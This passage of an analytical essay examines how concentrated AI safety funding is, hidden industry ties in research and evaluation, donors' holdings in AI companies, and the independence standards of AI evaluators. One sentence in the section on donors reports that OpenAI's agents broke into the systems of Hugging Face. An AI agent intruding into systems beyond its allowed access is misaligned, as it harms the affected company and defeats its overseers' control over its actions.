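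### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt studies and criticises the network of groups that warn of catastrophe from AI. By November 2025 she had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. Fortune (2025) reported that White House AI adviser David Sacks had used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her October 2026 map combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections. These total $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving.

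The 71% comes to about $2.04 billion, which is much more than Coefficient Giving had granted for AI safety by the end of 2025. McAleese estimated that it granted about $336 million from 2017 to roughly the end of 2023. Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. These total about $855 million, though the definitions differ somewhat. Most of the remaining $1.19 billion is probably for 2026, when Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion. Some of that was still a forecast in October.

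Removing the 2026 money has a large effect on the total. The effect on Coefficient Giving's share depends on what happens to the other funders' $835 million:

| What counts | Coefficient Giving | Other funders | Total | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map's headline figures | $2,044m | $835m | $2,879m | 71% |
| Coefficient Giving to the end of 2025, others unchanged | $855m | $835m | $1,690m | 51% |
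| Both reduced in the same proportion | $855m | $349m | $1,204m | 71% |
| Research only, if it is two-thirds of Coefficient Giving's past grants and one-third of the others' | $570m | $116m | $686m | 83% |

The proportions in the last two rows are assumptions. The second row almost certainly overcorrects, because it removes one funder's projections and keeps everyone else's. Removing transfers would raise Coefficient Giving's share, since some of the money listed under regranting organisations originally came from Coefficient Giving.

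Past research grants therefore probably total about $1 billion or less, well under half of the map's total. But one funder could easily still account for most of the philanthropic money after this correction, and its share might even be larger. Checking this would require coding each row of the map by date, original donor and purpose.

The New York Post published even larger totals in an article about a report by the Bull Moose Project, a political group. It said a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The same article put donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the article's account of the report deceptive. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all its causes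 since 2014, including malaria and farm animal welfare, so $5.9 billion can't plausibly be the total for AI safety.

### The HHI for 2025, and one very large grant

The bulletin's 2025 figures are the best recent basis for an HHI: $400 million for Coefficient Giving, $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $30 million for the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, $10 million for Schmidt Sciences and $6 million for the crowdfunding platform Manifund. The bulletin has only one figure each for two other funds, $10 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. The calculation here includes both on the assumption that they apply to 2025.

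The total is $554 million, and the HHI is (400² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 10² + 10² + 6² + 3²) / 554², or 0.54. Coefficient Giving's share accounts for 0.52 of that 0.54, so errors in the small funds' figures would hardly change the result.

An error in Coefficient Giving's figure matters more. The bulletin's $400 million is the sum of 226 public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, while Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so neither is for research alone. Using the lower figure reduces Coefficient Giving's share to 70% and the HHI to 0.51.

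The field was much smaller in 2023. McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million. The HHI for these three funders is 0.47, and Open Philanthropy's share of their combined spending is 57%. Its giving has since grown roughly eightfold, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's has barely grown.

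In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that plans to automate part of alignment research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The next table adds the grant to the 2025 figures.

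| How the grant enters the 2025 figures | Amount added | Coefficient Giving's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $0 | 72% | 0.54 |
| One year's payment, if spread evenly over four years | $40m | 74% | 0.57 |
| The base only | $108m | 77% | 0.60 |
| The full amount | $160m | 78% | 0.63 |

A single grant can therefore raise the HHI by 0.03 to 0.09, depending on how it is counted. Who makes the grant affects the result even more. If a new funder had given Resolution the same $160 million, the HHI would have fallen to 0.38.

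New funders may reduce concentration in 2026. The bulletin forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI) and $100 million from Macroscopic. With the smaller funds included, Coefficient Giving's share would be 56% and the HHI 0.37. Without the Resolution grant, the HHI would be 0.34.

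These are weak forecasts. For Longview, the bulletin's compiler doubled the growth in a running total on its website during the first half of the year. The money also depends partly on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily invested in them.

The HHI for funders also doesn't show how few organisations receive the money. Coefficient Giving's commitments to Resolution, Redwood Research (more than $70 million over two years) and Epoch AI come to about $298 million, close to 30% of what it expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, so a total that stopped at the end of July would have been much lower.

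### What companies and governments spend

These figures leave out most of what AI companies spend on safety. Companies don't fund their own staff through grants, so the staff's salaries and computing costs don't appear in grant databases, and company accounts don't usually separate safety research from other spending.

McAleese tried to fill this gap for 2023. He estimated the size of each company's safety team, multiplied it by the median salary, and doubled the result to cover other costs. For Anthropic, he assumed 10 to 40 safety researchers at about $600,000 each. His total for Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low because the companies would spend more than nonprofits on computing.

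He also estimated academic funding at $11 million for 2023, most of it from a programme of the US National Science Foundation. Adding companies and academia to the three philanthropic funders raises the total to about $123 million and cuts Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 37%. This total counts some money twice, because Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the science foundation's $20 million programme. In the public award records, the full $20 million would appear as government funding.

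These estimates are now badly out of date, but the method still gives a sense of scale. At $600,000 each, about 670 safety researchers would cost as much as Coefficient Giving's $400 million in 2025. With large computing budgets, it would take fewer researchers to reach that total. In a hypothetical case where three companies had each spent $200 million on safety in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share of the combined total would have been 35% instead of 72%, and the HHI would have been 0.21. Any realistic figure for company spending would lower the share substantially.

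The amounts that companies do publish are mostly gifts to outsiders. Besides OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, they include $10 million in grants that OpenAI offered in 2023 and a $10 million fund announced the same year by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These sums are small compared with what a large safety team costs. Some other corporate giving isn't for research. For instance, The Next Web reports that Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, which could be counted as research funding by mistake because of the word "fellows".

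The OpenAI Foundation's money could count as either philanthropic or company funding, because the foundation is a nonprofit that makes grants but its wealth comes from shares in OpenAI. Counting its expected $250 million for 2026 as company funding would raise Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic funding from 56% to 65%.

Government budgets are easier to find but hard to compare with grants. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. This was more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year, but the money covered more than one year, and the institute also tests models and advises ministers. Leaving such bodies out makes philanthropy look dominant, while counting their whole budgets overstates how much research governments fund.

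Grant records support the claim that one funder dominates philanthropic giving for AI safety, but not the claim that it dominates funding for the whole field, because AI companies' own spending on safety research could be larger than all the grants combined.

### Linking grants to papers

A grant number is the surest link between a grant and a paper. Public funders generally ask researchers to quote one, and UK Research and Innovation also publishes lists of papers that grant holders have reported. Philanthropic funders in AI safety rarely have grant numbers to quote, so an analyst has to match grants to papers by recipient, topic and dates. For the University of Texas grant, the analyst would look for papers on AI safety and complexity theory by researchers at the university from 2025 onwards, then check their acknowledgements, though asking the researcher would be quicker and more reliable.

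Grant records can link a funder to particular papers when a grant has a narrow purpose, but general support, which an organisation can spend as it likes, goes into a common budget. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support (2026)* reports commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. If such money pays for salaries, rent and computing across an organisation, even the organisation cannot say which funder paid for which paper.

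An analyst then has to choose a rule for crediting papers to funders. Suppose an organisation publishes 40 papers in a year when one funder supplies 60% of its budget as general support. Crediting the funder with every paper gives 40, dividing credit by budget share gives 24, and requiring a grant for the specific project gives none. Dividing by budget share works like fractional counting of affiliations, and is usually the best choice for measuring concentration. But it assumes every paper used the budget in the same way, which isn't true if, for example, a government grant paid for one team.

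Resolution's early papers will be unusually easy to code. It says that Coefficient Giving is its only funder to start with, so these papers can all count towards Coefficient Giving even if no acknowledgement names a grant. But the $108 million base includes a small budget for regranting to outside researchers, who may thank only Resolution. Resolution also hopes to raise money elsewhere, and once it does, coding its papers will require budget shares, as it does for other organisations.

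The delay between grants and papers complicates every method. A paper may appear two or three years after the grant that paid for it, so dividing a year's papers by the same year's grants mixes different projects. Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly doubled in 2025 and are set to nearly triple in 2026, so most of the papers that appeared in 2026 must have come from the much smaller budgets of earlier years. Part of the gap between its 5% share of conference papers and its 72% share of philanthropic money could exist because some of the papers it funded haven't been written yet.

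## Ties that papers do not disclose

Grant records list payments, but they don't show that an author used to consult for OpenAI, or that the donor behind a grant owns shares in Anthropic. Researchers look for ties like these by comparing a paper's disclosures with other public records about its authors and funders.

### How to audit a disclosure

The auditor starts with a set of papers and a list of companies, then searches for money, jobs and joint papers that link each author to those companies. These links usually appear in CVs, companies' lists of award winners, and the affiliations and acknowledgements on the author's earlier papers. The auditor dates each link, and those recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rule count as disclosable ties. The auditor then reads the paper to check whether the authors mentioned them.

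The dates matter because disclosure rules cover the past three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. An author whose funding from Google ended four and a half years before she submitted a paper would break the rule at *Science* if she didn't mention it, but not at *Nature* or *PNAS*.

All of these records have gaps. A CV may list a gift that never led to a paper, but the author decides what to include. Award lists cover only the awards companies choose to announce. Earlier papers reveal co-authors at companies but rarely consulting work or shares. It is therefore much easier to prove that an author has a tie than that she has none.

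### Company money at four universities

In an early study, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched for researchers' ties to industry but did not check what the researchers' papers disclosed. They used personal websites and CVs to find out whether 267 tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They couldn't tell for 118 people (44%).

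| Faculty | Company funding | None listed | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The headline figure of 52% is 77 of the 149 people whose funding was known. The share for the whole group would be between 29% (77/267), if none of the other 118 had company money, and 73% (195/267), if all of them did. The upper limit would be higher if any of the 72 people in the "none" column had company money. Abdalla and Abdalla treated published CVs as complete, though they accepted that some people might have left awards out.

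People with known funding may also differ from the rest. A professor with many awards has more reason to publish a full CV, which would make the 52% figure too high. But someone worried about how company money looked might leave it off their CV, which would make the figure too low.

Abdalla and Abdalla stress that the share rises from 52% to 58% among faculty who had published on AI ethics, and they conclude that companies can influence what most AI ethicists work on. But the share is also 58% among AI faculty in general. They included that group because companies' growing interest in AI might explain the difference, and on these numbers it explains all of it. The results therefore give no evidence that companies were especially keen to fund ethicists.

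They also used a broader measure that added graduate funding and any past job, including internships and consulting. On this measure, 84% of all faculty with known histories had a financial tie, as did 32 of the 33 ethics faculty with known histories. This finding is more robust, because the ethics share would be 65% even if all 16 ethics faculty with unknown histories had no tie. However, the ties can be very weak, since an internship from decades ago counts as much as a current grant.

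The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its data end in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and the four universities attract more company money than most. Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with tobacco companies, which funded scientists to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. They added that internal documents from court cases had exposed the tobacco companies' motives, and that without similar documents they could not prove that technology companies meant to influence academics.

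### An audit of social media research

The fullest recent audit covers social media research, not AI safety. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles, written by 1,210 authors and published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched OpenAlex and company announcements of grants and fellowships for authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand against another source.

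| What they looked for | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| An author employed by one of the companies | 8% |
| A competing interest declared by the authors | 13% |
| A tie mentioned anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| A disclosable tie in public data | 49% |

Well under half of the papers with a disclosable tie mentioned one. The authors declared no competing interests in 227 papers, and 42% of those papers had a disclosable tie.

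The most common type of tie in the 49% was collaboration, which means that an author had recently worked with a company employee, perhaps without receiving any money. Funding came second, and employment was fairly rare. The 49% therefore does not mean that companies paid for half of the research, and the figure would probably be lower if it counted only financial ties.

The same rule would probably flag a very large share of AI safety papers, because university researchers who publish at the main AI conferences often co-author papers with company employees. An audit of AI safety research should report financial ties and co-authorship separately.

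Bak-Coleman and colleagues name no funder in the main text, but they describe their own ties at length. Two of the four authors belong to a University of Washington centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, one of the companies in the study. One of the two was also listed as senior staff on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received none of the money.

### Editors, reviewers and the 80% estimate

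Journal editors choose reviewers and decide what to publish, so their ties matter too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and found that 34% of these editors had a disclosable tie, compared with 21% of authors. Editors with a recent tie handled about a third of the 167 papers, and none of those papers mentioned the editor's tie, though the editors may have told the journal privately.

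Most reviewers are anonymous, but 49 papers named 82 of them. About 30% of those reviewers had a tie recent enough to disclose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used this rate to estimate that 80% of all the papers (range 74% to 85%) had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie.

The estimate is easy to misread because it counts a whole paper if even one person involved has a tie. Suppose a paper has four authors, an editor and two reviewers, and each has an independent 21% chance of having a tie. The chance that at least one of the seven has a tie is 1 − 0.79⁷, or 81%. So a figure close to 80% can arise even if about four-fifths of the people involved have no tie.

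The paper's count of 194 articles with a known author or editor tie also looks wrong. It leaves 101 articles. If each of these has two reviewers, and each reviewer has a 29.9% chance of a tie, 51% of the 101 would have a tied reviewer and the total would come to 83%. The 194 is 66% of all 295 articles, but the 66% seems to describe only the 167 with academic editors. Applying it to those alone, and the 49% author rate to the other 128, gives about 173 articles with a known tie. Adding half of the remaining 122 brings the total to 80%. The published estimate is therefore probably right and the 194 a mistake, though both totals fall within the stated range.

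The assumption that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named is weaker. The true figure is higher than 80% if reviewers with ties prefer to stay anonymous, and lower if the named reviewers are mostly senior people, who have had more time to form ties.

### How few researchers hold most of the ties

To measure concentration, Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted company-years. Working with or receiving money from both Meta and Google in the same year counts as two company-years. Authors averaged 1.27 company-years, and the highest total was 33. The Gini coefficient was 0.919, and the top 10% of authors had 79% of all company-years.

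Much of that inequality comes from the large majority of authors who have no ties. If the 21% with a tie all had equal numbers of company-years, the Gini would already be 0.79. An overall Gini of 0.919 therefore implies a Gini of about 0.6 among the authors with ties, which is still very unequal. The paper's phrase "total industry investment" is misleading because the measure does not account for amounts, and a year of unpaid collaboration counts as much as a year with a million-dollar grant.

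Authors with three or more papers in the sample were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see this as a shortage of prominent independent researchers, but they say they can't tell whether prominence attracts companies or company support helps people become prominent. Part of the pattern arises because prolific authors have more co-authors and more acknowledgements in which an auditor can find a tie.

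Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others, counting citations, news stories, policy documents and social media posts. Companies control data that outsiders can't get, so some of these papers may have attracted attention because nobody else could have done the work.

### The topic result

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also tested whether papers with company ties covered different subjects from papers without them. They grouped papers that cited similar work, which produced five clusters of 31 to 82 papers each: misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. If ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers in every cluster would have one.

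Ties were about as common as expected in three clusters. They were more common than expected in the misinformation cluster, where the abstracts often described experiments on people sharing false headlines, and rare in the platform dynamics cluster. This pattern fits the worry that companies prefer research on users' mistakes to research on the design of their products.

There are other explanations. A company's staff may publish more on misinformation, which would create more collaboration ties there. Physicists and mathematicians who model how information spreads may not need the company's data or money. The clusters also describe broad subjects, and the study didn't test whether papers with ties reached conclusions that suited the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether companies changed what researchers study or supported people who already studied it.

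The misinformation cluster had nearly twice as many papers as the platform dynamics cluster, but each paper received about half as many citations, so the two clusters had similar citation totals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that company funding may have helped produce the extra papers.

### Why the 14% is not a multiplier

Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the method used for the authors against the company funding that editors listed on their CVs. Published acknowledgements and company award lists revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Meta accounted for 61% of the missing years and Google for 32%.

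The true number of ties cannot be estimated by multiplying the number found by seven, because the 14% counts years and the 49% counts papers. Dividing 49% by 0.14 would give 350% of papers, which is impossible.

An auditor who finds one in seven years of funding (14%) may have found all the funded editors or only one in seven of them. Suppose Meta funded one editor for seven years and public data show only one of those years. The auditor has still identified the only editor with a tie, so the count of editors needs no correction. If Meta instead funded seven editors for one year each and public data show only one of them, the auditor has missed six people, and the count should be multiplied by seven.

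The high Gini suggests that the social media field is closer to the first case, because the same people have many years of support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also note that many of the missing ties may be redundant. A missing year can still matter if it is the only one recent enough to fall within a journal's disclosure period.

The 14% also covers only funding, while the 49% includes jobs and joint papers, which are easier to find in public records. Editors are a small and fairly senior group whose funding may differ from that of other authors. The estimate is also imprecise, with a range of 5% to 25%. Still, the result is good evidence that audits based on public data miss a lot of company money. To find out how many papers these audits miss, someone would have to collect CVs from a random sample of authors and repeat the paper count with and without the CVs.

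An AI safety audit would need its own figure, and recall would probably be much higher for published grants than for API credits.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

An author's competing-interest statement normally covers the author's own finances but not the investments of the donor who paid for the grant. So a researcher with philanthropic funding could truthfully declare no ties to AI companies even if the donor owned a large stake in one.

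This matters in AI safety because several major donors invested early in the AI industry or are suspected of having large holdings in it. According to Longterm Wiki, a website that a program compiles largely from other sources, Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. The site estimates his stake at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, worth about $3 billion to $9 billion when investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion in January 2026. It also reports that he moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025.

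Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's partner foundation, would be an obvious recipient of those Anthropic shares, but there is little public evidence that it holds them. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which summarises the foundation's tax filings, puts its total assets at $7.94 billion in 2024. That was before the reported transfer, and a total doesn't show which shares a foundation owns. The 2025 filing should help, because American private foundations have to report their investments, but it wouldn't show where the shares went if Moskovitz used another nonprofit.

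The value of any Anthropic holding has risen quickly. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. Shares worth $500 million at the earlier $350 billion valuation would be worth about $2.1 billion at $1.5 trillion, if the company issued no new shares in between.

Giving shares to a charity removes the donor's personal profit, but the charity still has an interest in the price because it can make larger grants if the shares gain value. The charity could remove that interest by selling the shares, or at least disclose it by publishing how much of its budget depends on them.

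Many more donors will soon be in this position. Pollard reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed. Only part of that money will go to AI safety, but Stan argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies could come to depend on what those companies are worth.

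A donor may own shares in a competitor of the company under investigation. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood is funded by Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving's main donor has a stake in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, that donor would gain from bad news about OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected Redwood's investigation, but a rule that required disclosure only of ties to the company under investigation would miss it.

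### The map of the AI Evaluator Forum

Donors' investments are most sensitive when the donors fund evaluators, the organisations that test AI companies' models and safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and members of the AI Evaluator Forum describe the field as small and new. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluation organisations set up the forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, states on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum.

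In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like that of senior employees to be "meaningfully independent". Joe Bak-Coleman responded that November in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) with a map of the forum's twelve member organisations. Bak-Coleman is also the lead author of the social media audit.

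His interactive map links AI companies, evaluators and charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. A simplified version adds the billionaires behind them, showing billionaires who both invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between all three kinds of organisation. He exempts a few members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

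One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at Georgetown's CSET and led the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Another is a METR board member and former chief operating officer who had also been a founding adviser at Transluce. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI, and both it and Transluce belong to the forum.

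Bak-Coleman compares the structure to oil companies' investors funding charities that pay for the industry's inspectors. He argues that independence depends partly on whether the public would trust such an arrangement, whatever the intentions of the people in it. He is a strong critic of the field, and his post dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". He says that the map is incomplete and that he used AI extensively to build it. Readers can check the map's precision by tracing each link to its source, but he does not estimate how many links it misses.

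*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* is more systematic and points in a similar direction. It covers 75 system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its tests. Of the 519 evaluations in the cards that the study could match to an evaluator and its funders, the developers ran 68% internally. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, some of them funded by the developers they help evaluate, and their funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. The internal share may matter more, because an employee who tests her employer's model has a closer tie than almost anyone on Bak-Coleman's map.

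### The replies and the rules

People involved in the forum answered Bak-Coleman by pointing to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the standard covers access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal of people with conflicts of interest. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) called the standard full of loopholes.

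His main objection is that its checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, could answer no. *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about the previous 48 months. He gives three cases:

- A METR evaluator was in talks about a job at Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment.
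- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his earlier job.

The first case is weaker than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR apparently disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't cover them. The third case is a better example of a gap. Bak-Coleman chose all three cases, so they show that such ties occur but not how often.

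AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest. Read broadly, this covers recent jobs, pending offers and perhaps donors' shares, but Bak-Coleman complains that no specific question prompts evaluators to mention them. The social media audit partly supports his view, since it found that authors often declared no competing interests despite recent ties that the journals' rules covered. However, those rules had specific time limits, so adding one to AEF-1 would not guarantee disclosure either.

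He also argues that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. His example is Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how OpenAI signed Goodfire in November 2026 as one of four outside assessors, along with METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

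The forum's letter is stricter on this point, because it says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. The main rules and policies treat different ties as follows:

| Tie | Source of the rule | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that depends on the findings | Forum letter | Not allowed |
| Other significant business with frontier AI companies | Forum letter | Not allowed |
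| A competitor's shares in the evaluator | AEF-1 | Must be disclosed |
| Staff who recently left the company | AEF-1 | No specific question |
| A donor's shares in an AI company | AEF-1 | No disclosure needed, according to Bak-Coleman |
| Donations from staff of frontier AI companies | METR | Refused |
| Free use of companies' models | METR | Accepted and disclosed |

METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. It would therefore count as company-supported if the coding rules for papers include any support, and as independent if they include only cash. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Elizabeth Barnes of METR adds that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff. A long ban on hiring people from those companies would therefore deprive it of much of the expertise it needs.

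METR's refusal of employees' donations will matter more once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares, but it doesn't exclude money from investors. METR's supporters include Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and donors who follow recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is one of the two donors Chen suspects of having large AI investments. METR's other funders include the UK AI Security Institute, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, so it has alternatives if one donor objects to its findings.

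To identify conflicts among the staff on a particular assessment, METR asks whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading the full details. Bak-Coleman quotes this test with approval but applies it to the whole network of donors and evaluators. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference in scope. METR can remove a conflicted employee from a project, but that does not address a conflict involving a donor who supports the whole organisation.

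AI companies have also set conditions for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators, and says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. This condition doesn't cover equity held by an evaluator's donors.

Philanthropic money still has a clear advantage over payment from the company being evaluated. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess. If evaluators refused money from these companies and from AI investors, they would depend mainly on governments and the remaining foundations. Some could probably manage, but the field would be smaller unless those funders gave a lot more.

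### What a network map can show about independence

Bak-Coleman's map is useful for finding conflicts of interest that an evaluator's report should discuss. It can show that two apparently separate organisations have the same donor, or that an evaluator's director once worked for the company under evaluation. A reader could not easily collect these facts from individual papers.

A line on the map shows little about how strong a tie is. A grant that supplies 2% of an evaluator's budget looks the same as one that supplies 80%, although the evaluator could easily manage without the first, and an old job looks the same as a current job offer. The map can't show a recusal, because a person who steps aside from an evaluation still works for the organisation.

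Long chains of ties are especially weak evidence. If a billionaire owns shares in a company and funds a charity that funds an evaluator, the map connects the company to the evaluator in three steps. In a field with a few large donors and a small pool of specialists, almost any two organisations will be three or four steps apart. Mapping evaluators in aviation or medicine under the same rules, as a comparison, would show whether AI evaluators are unusually close to the industry they examine.

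The map would be much more informative if it included dates, amounts and roles. For each grant, the compiler could record its share of the evaluator's budget and whether the donor could withdraw it early. For each former company employee, the compiler could record when they left, whether they still had shares, and whether they worked on an evaluation of that company. For every published evaluation, the compiler could then compare each named contributor's ties with the conflict statement, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media papers, and report how many recent ties the evaluators had left out.

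## Whether research topics differ by employer and funder

Ties to companies matter more if researchers with those ties study different topics from other researchers. Researchers usually test this by sorting papers by topic, grouping them by employer or funder, and comparing each topic's share of each group's papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did this for social media research, where few papers on platform dynamics had company ties. For AI safety, one large study has compared companies with universities, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared philanthropic funders.

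### What to hold constant

The cpublication year matters because topics become more or less popular over time. Suppose interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers, made up 10% of everyone's safety papers in 2021 and 40% in 2025. A university that published half its papers in each year would have 25% on interpretability. A company that published a fifth of its papers in 2021 and the rest in 2025 would have 34%, even though the two had the same percentage in each year. Comparing the groups year by year removes this misleading difference.

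The mix of safety and ethics papers differs between conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 97% of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing. About a third of the 4,226 ethics papers appeared at three specialist conferences, so a comparison that leaves those out undercounts ethics research.

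The definition of safety can change the mix of funders and also create a false difference in topics. Interpretability made up 35% of Silva's safety papers, but would make up only 12% if safety included ethics. If most of the ethics papers came from universities, the broader definition would lower interpretability's share more at universities than at companies, making it look more like a company speciality.

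Access to models and data is the hardest thing to hold constant. Outsiders can't study the internals of a company's model unless the company publishes the weights or grants them access, and only the company has full records of how customers use it. A university may therefore publish little about deployed products because it lacks the data.

### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the work.

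They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly by searching OpenAlex for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". They used a keyword screen and then an OpenAI model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and used a model to assign each one to one of eight categories. They do not report checking these labels against human readers' judgments. The table gives their fractional counts.

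| Papers, counted fractionally | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety and reliability | 255 | 438 |
| High-risk uses and behaviours | 67 | 217 |

Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues give the shares as 16% and 12%, though 255 out of 1,527 is closer to 17%. (Two of their tables have a row called "All Generative AI" that actually leaves out the safety papers, so dividing one row by the other gives shares that are too high.)

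Within safety research, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while ethics and bias were much more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues write in their summary that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

They base much of this on citations, which a few famous papers can dominate, so counts of papers are a safer basis for comparing topics. The companies' papers had 78 citations on average and the universities' had 22. Gnewuch and colleagues also found more citations for company-funded papers. The data lacked the full record of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including that paper would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations by nearly three-quarters. It is an alignment paper, so the companies would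 have looked even more focused on alignment.

### The 4% and the 6%

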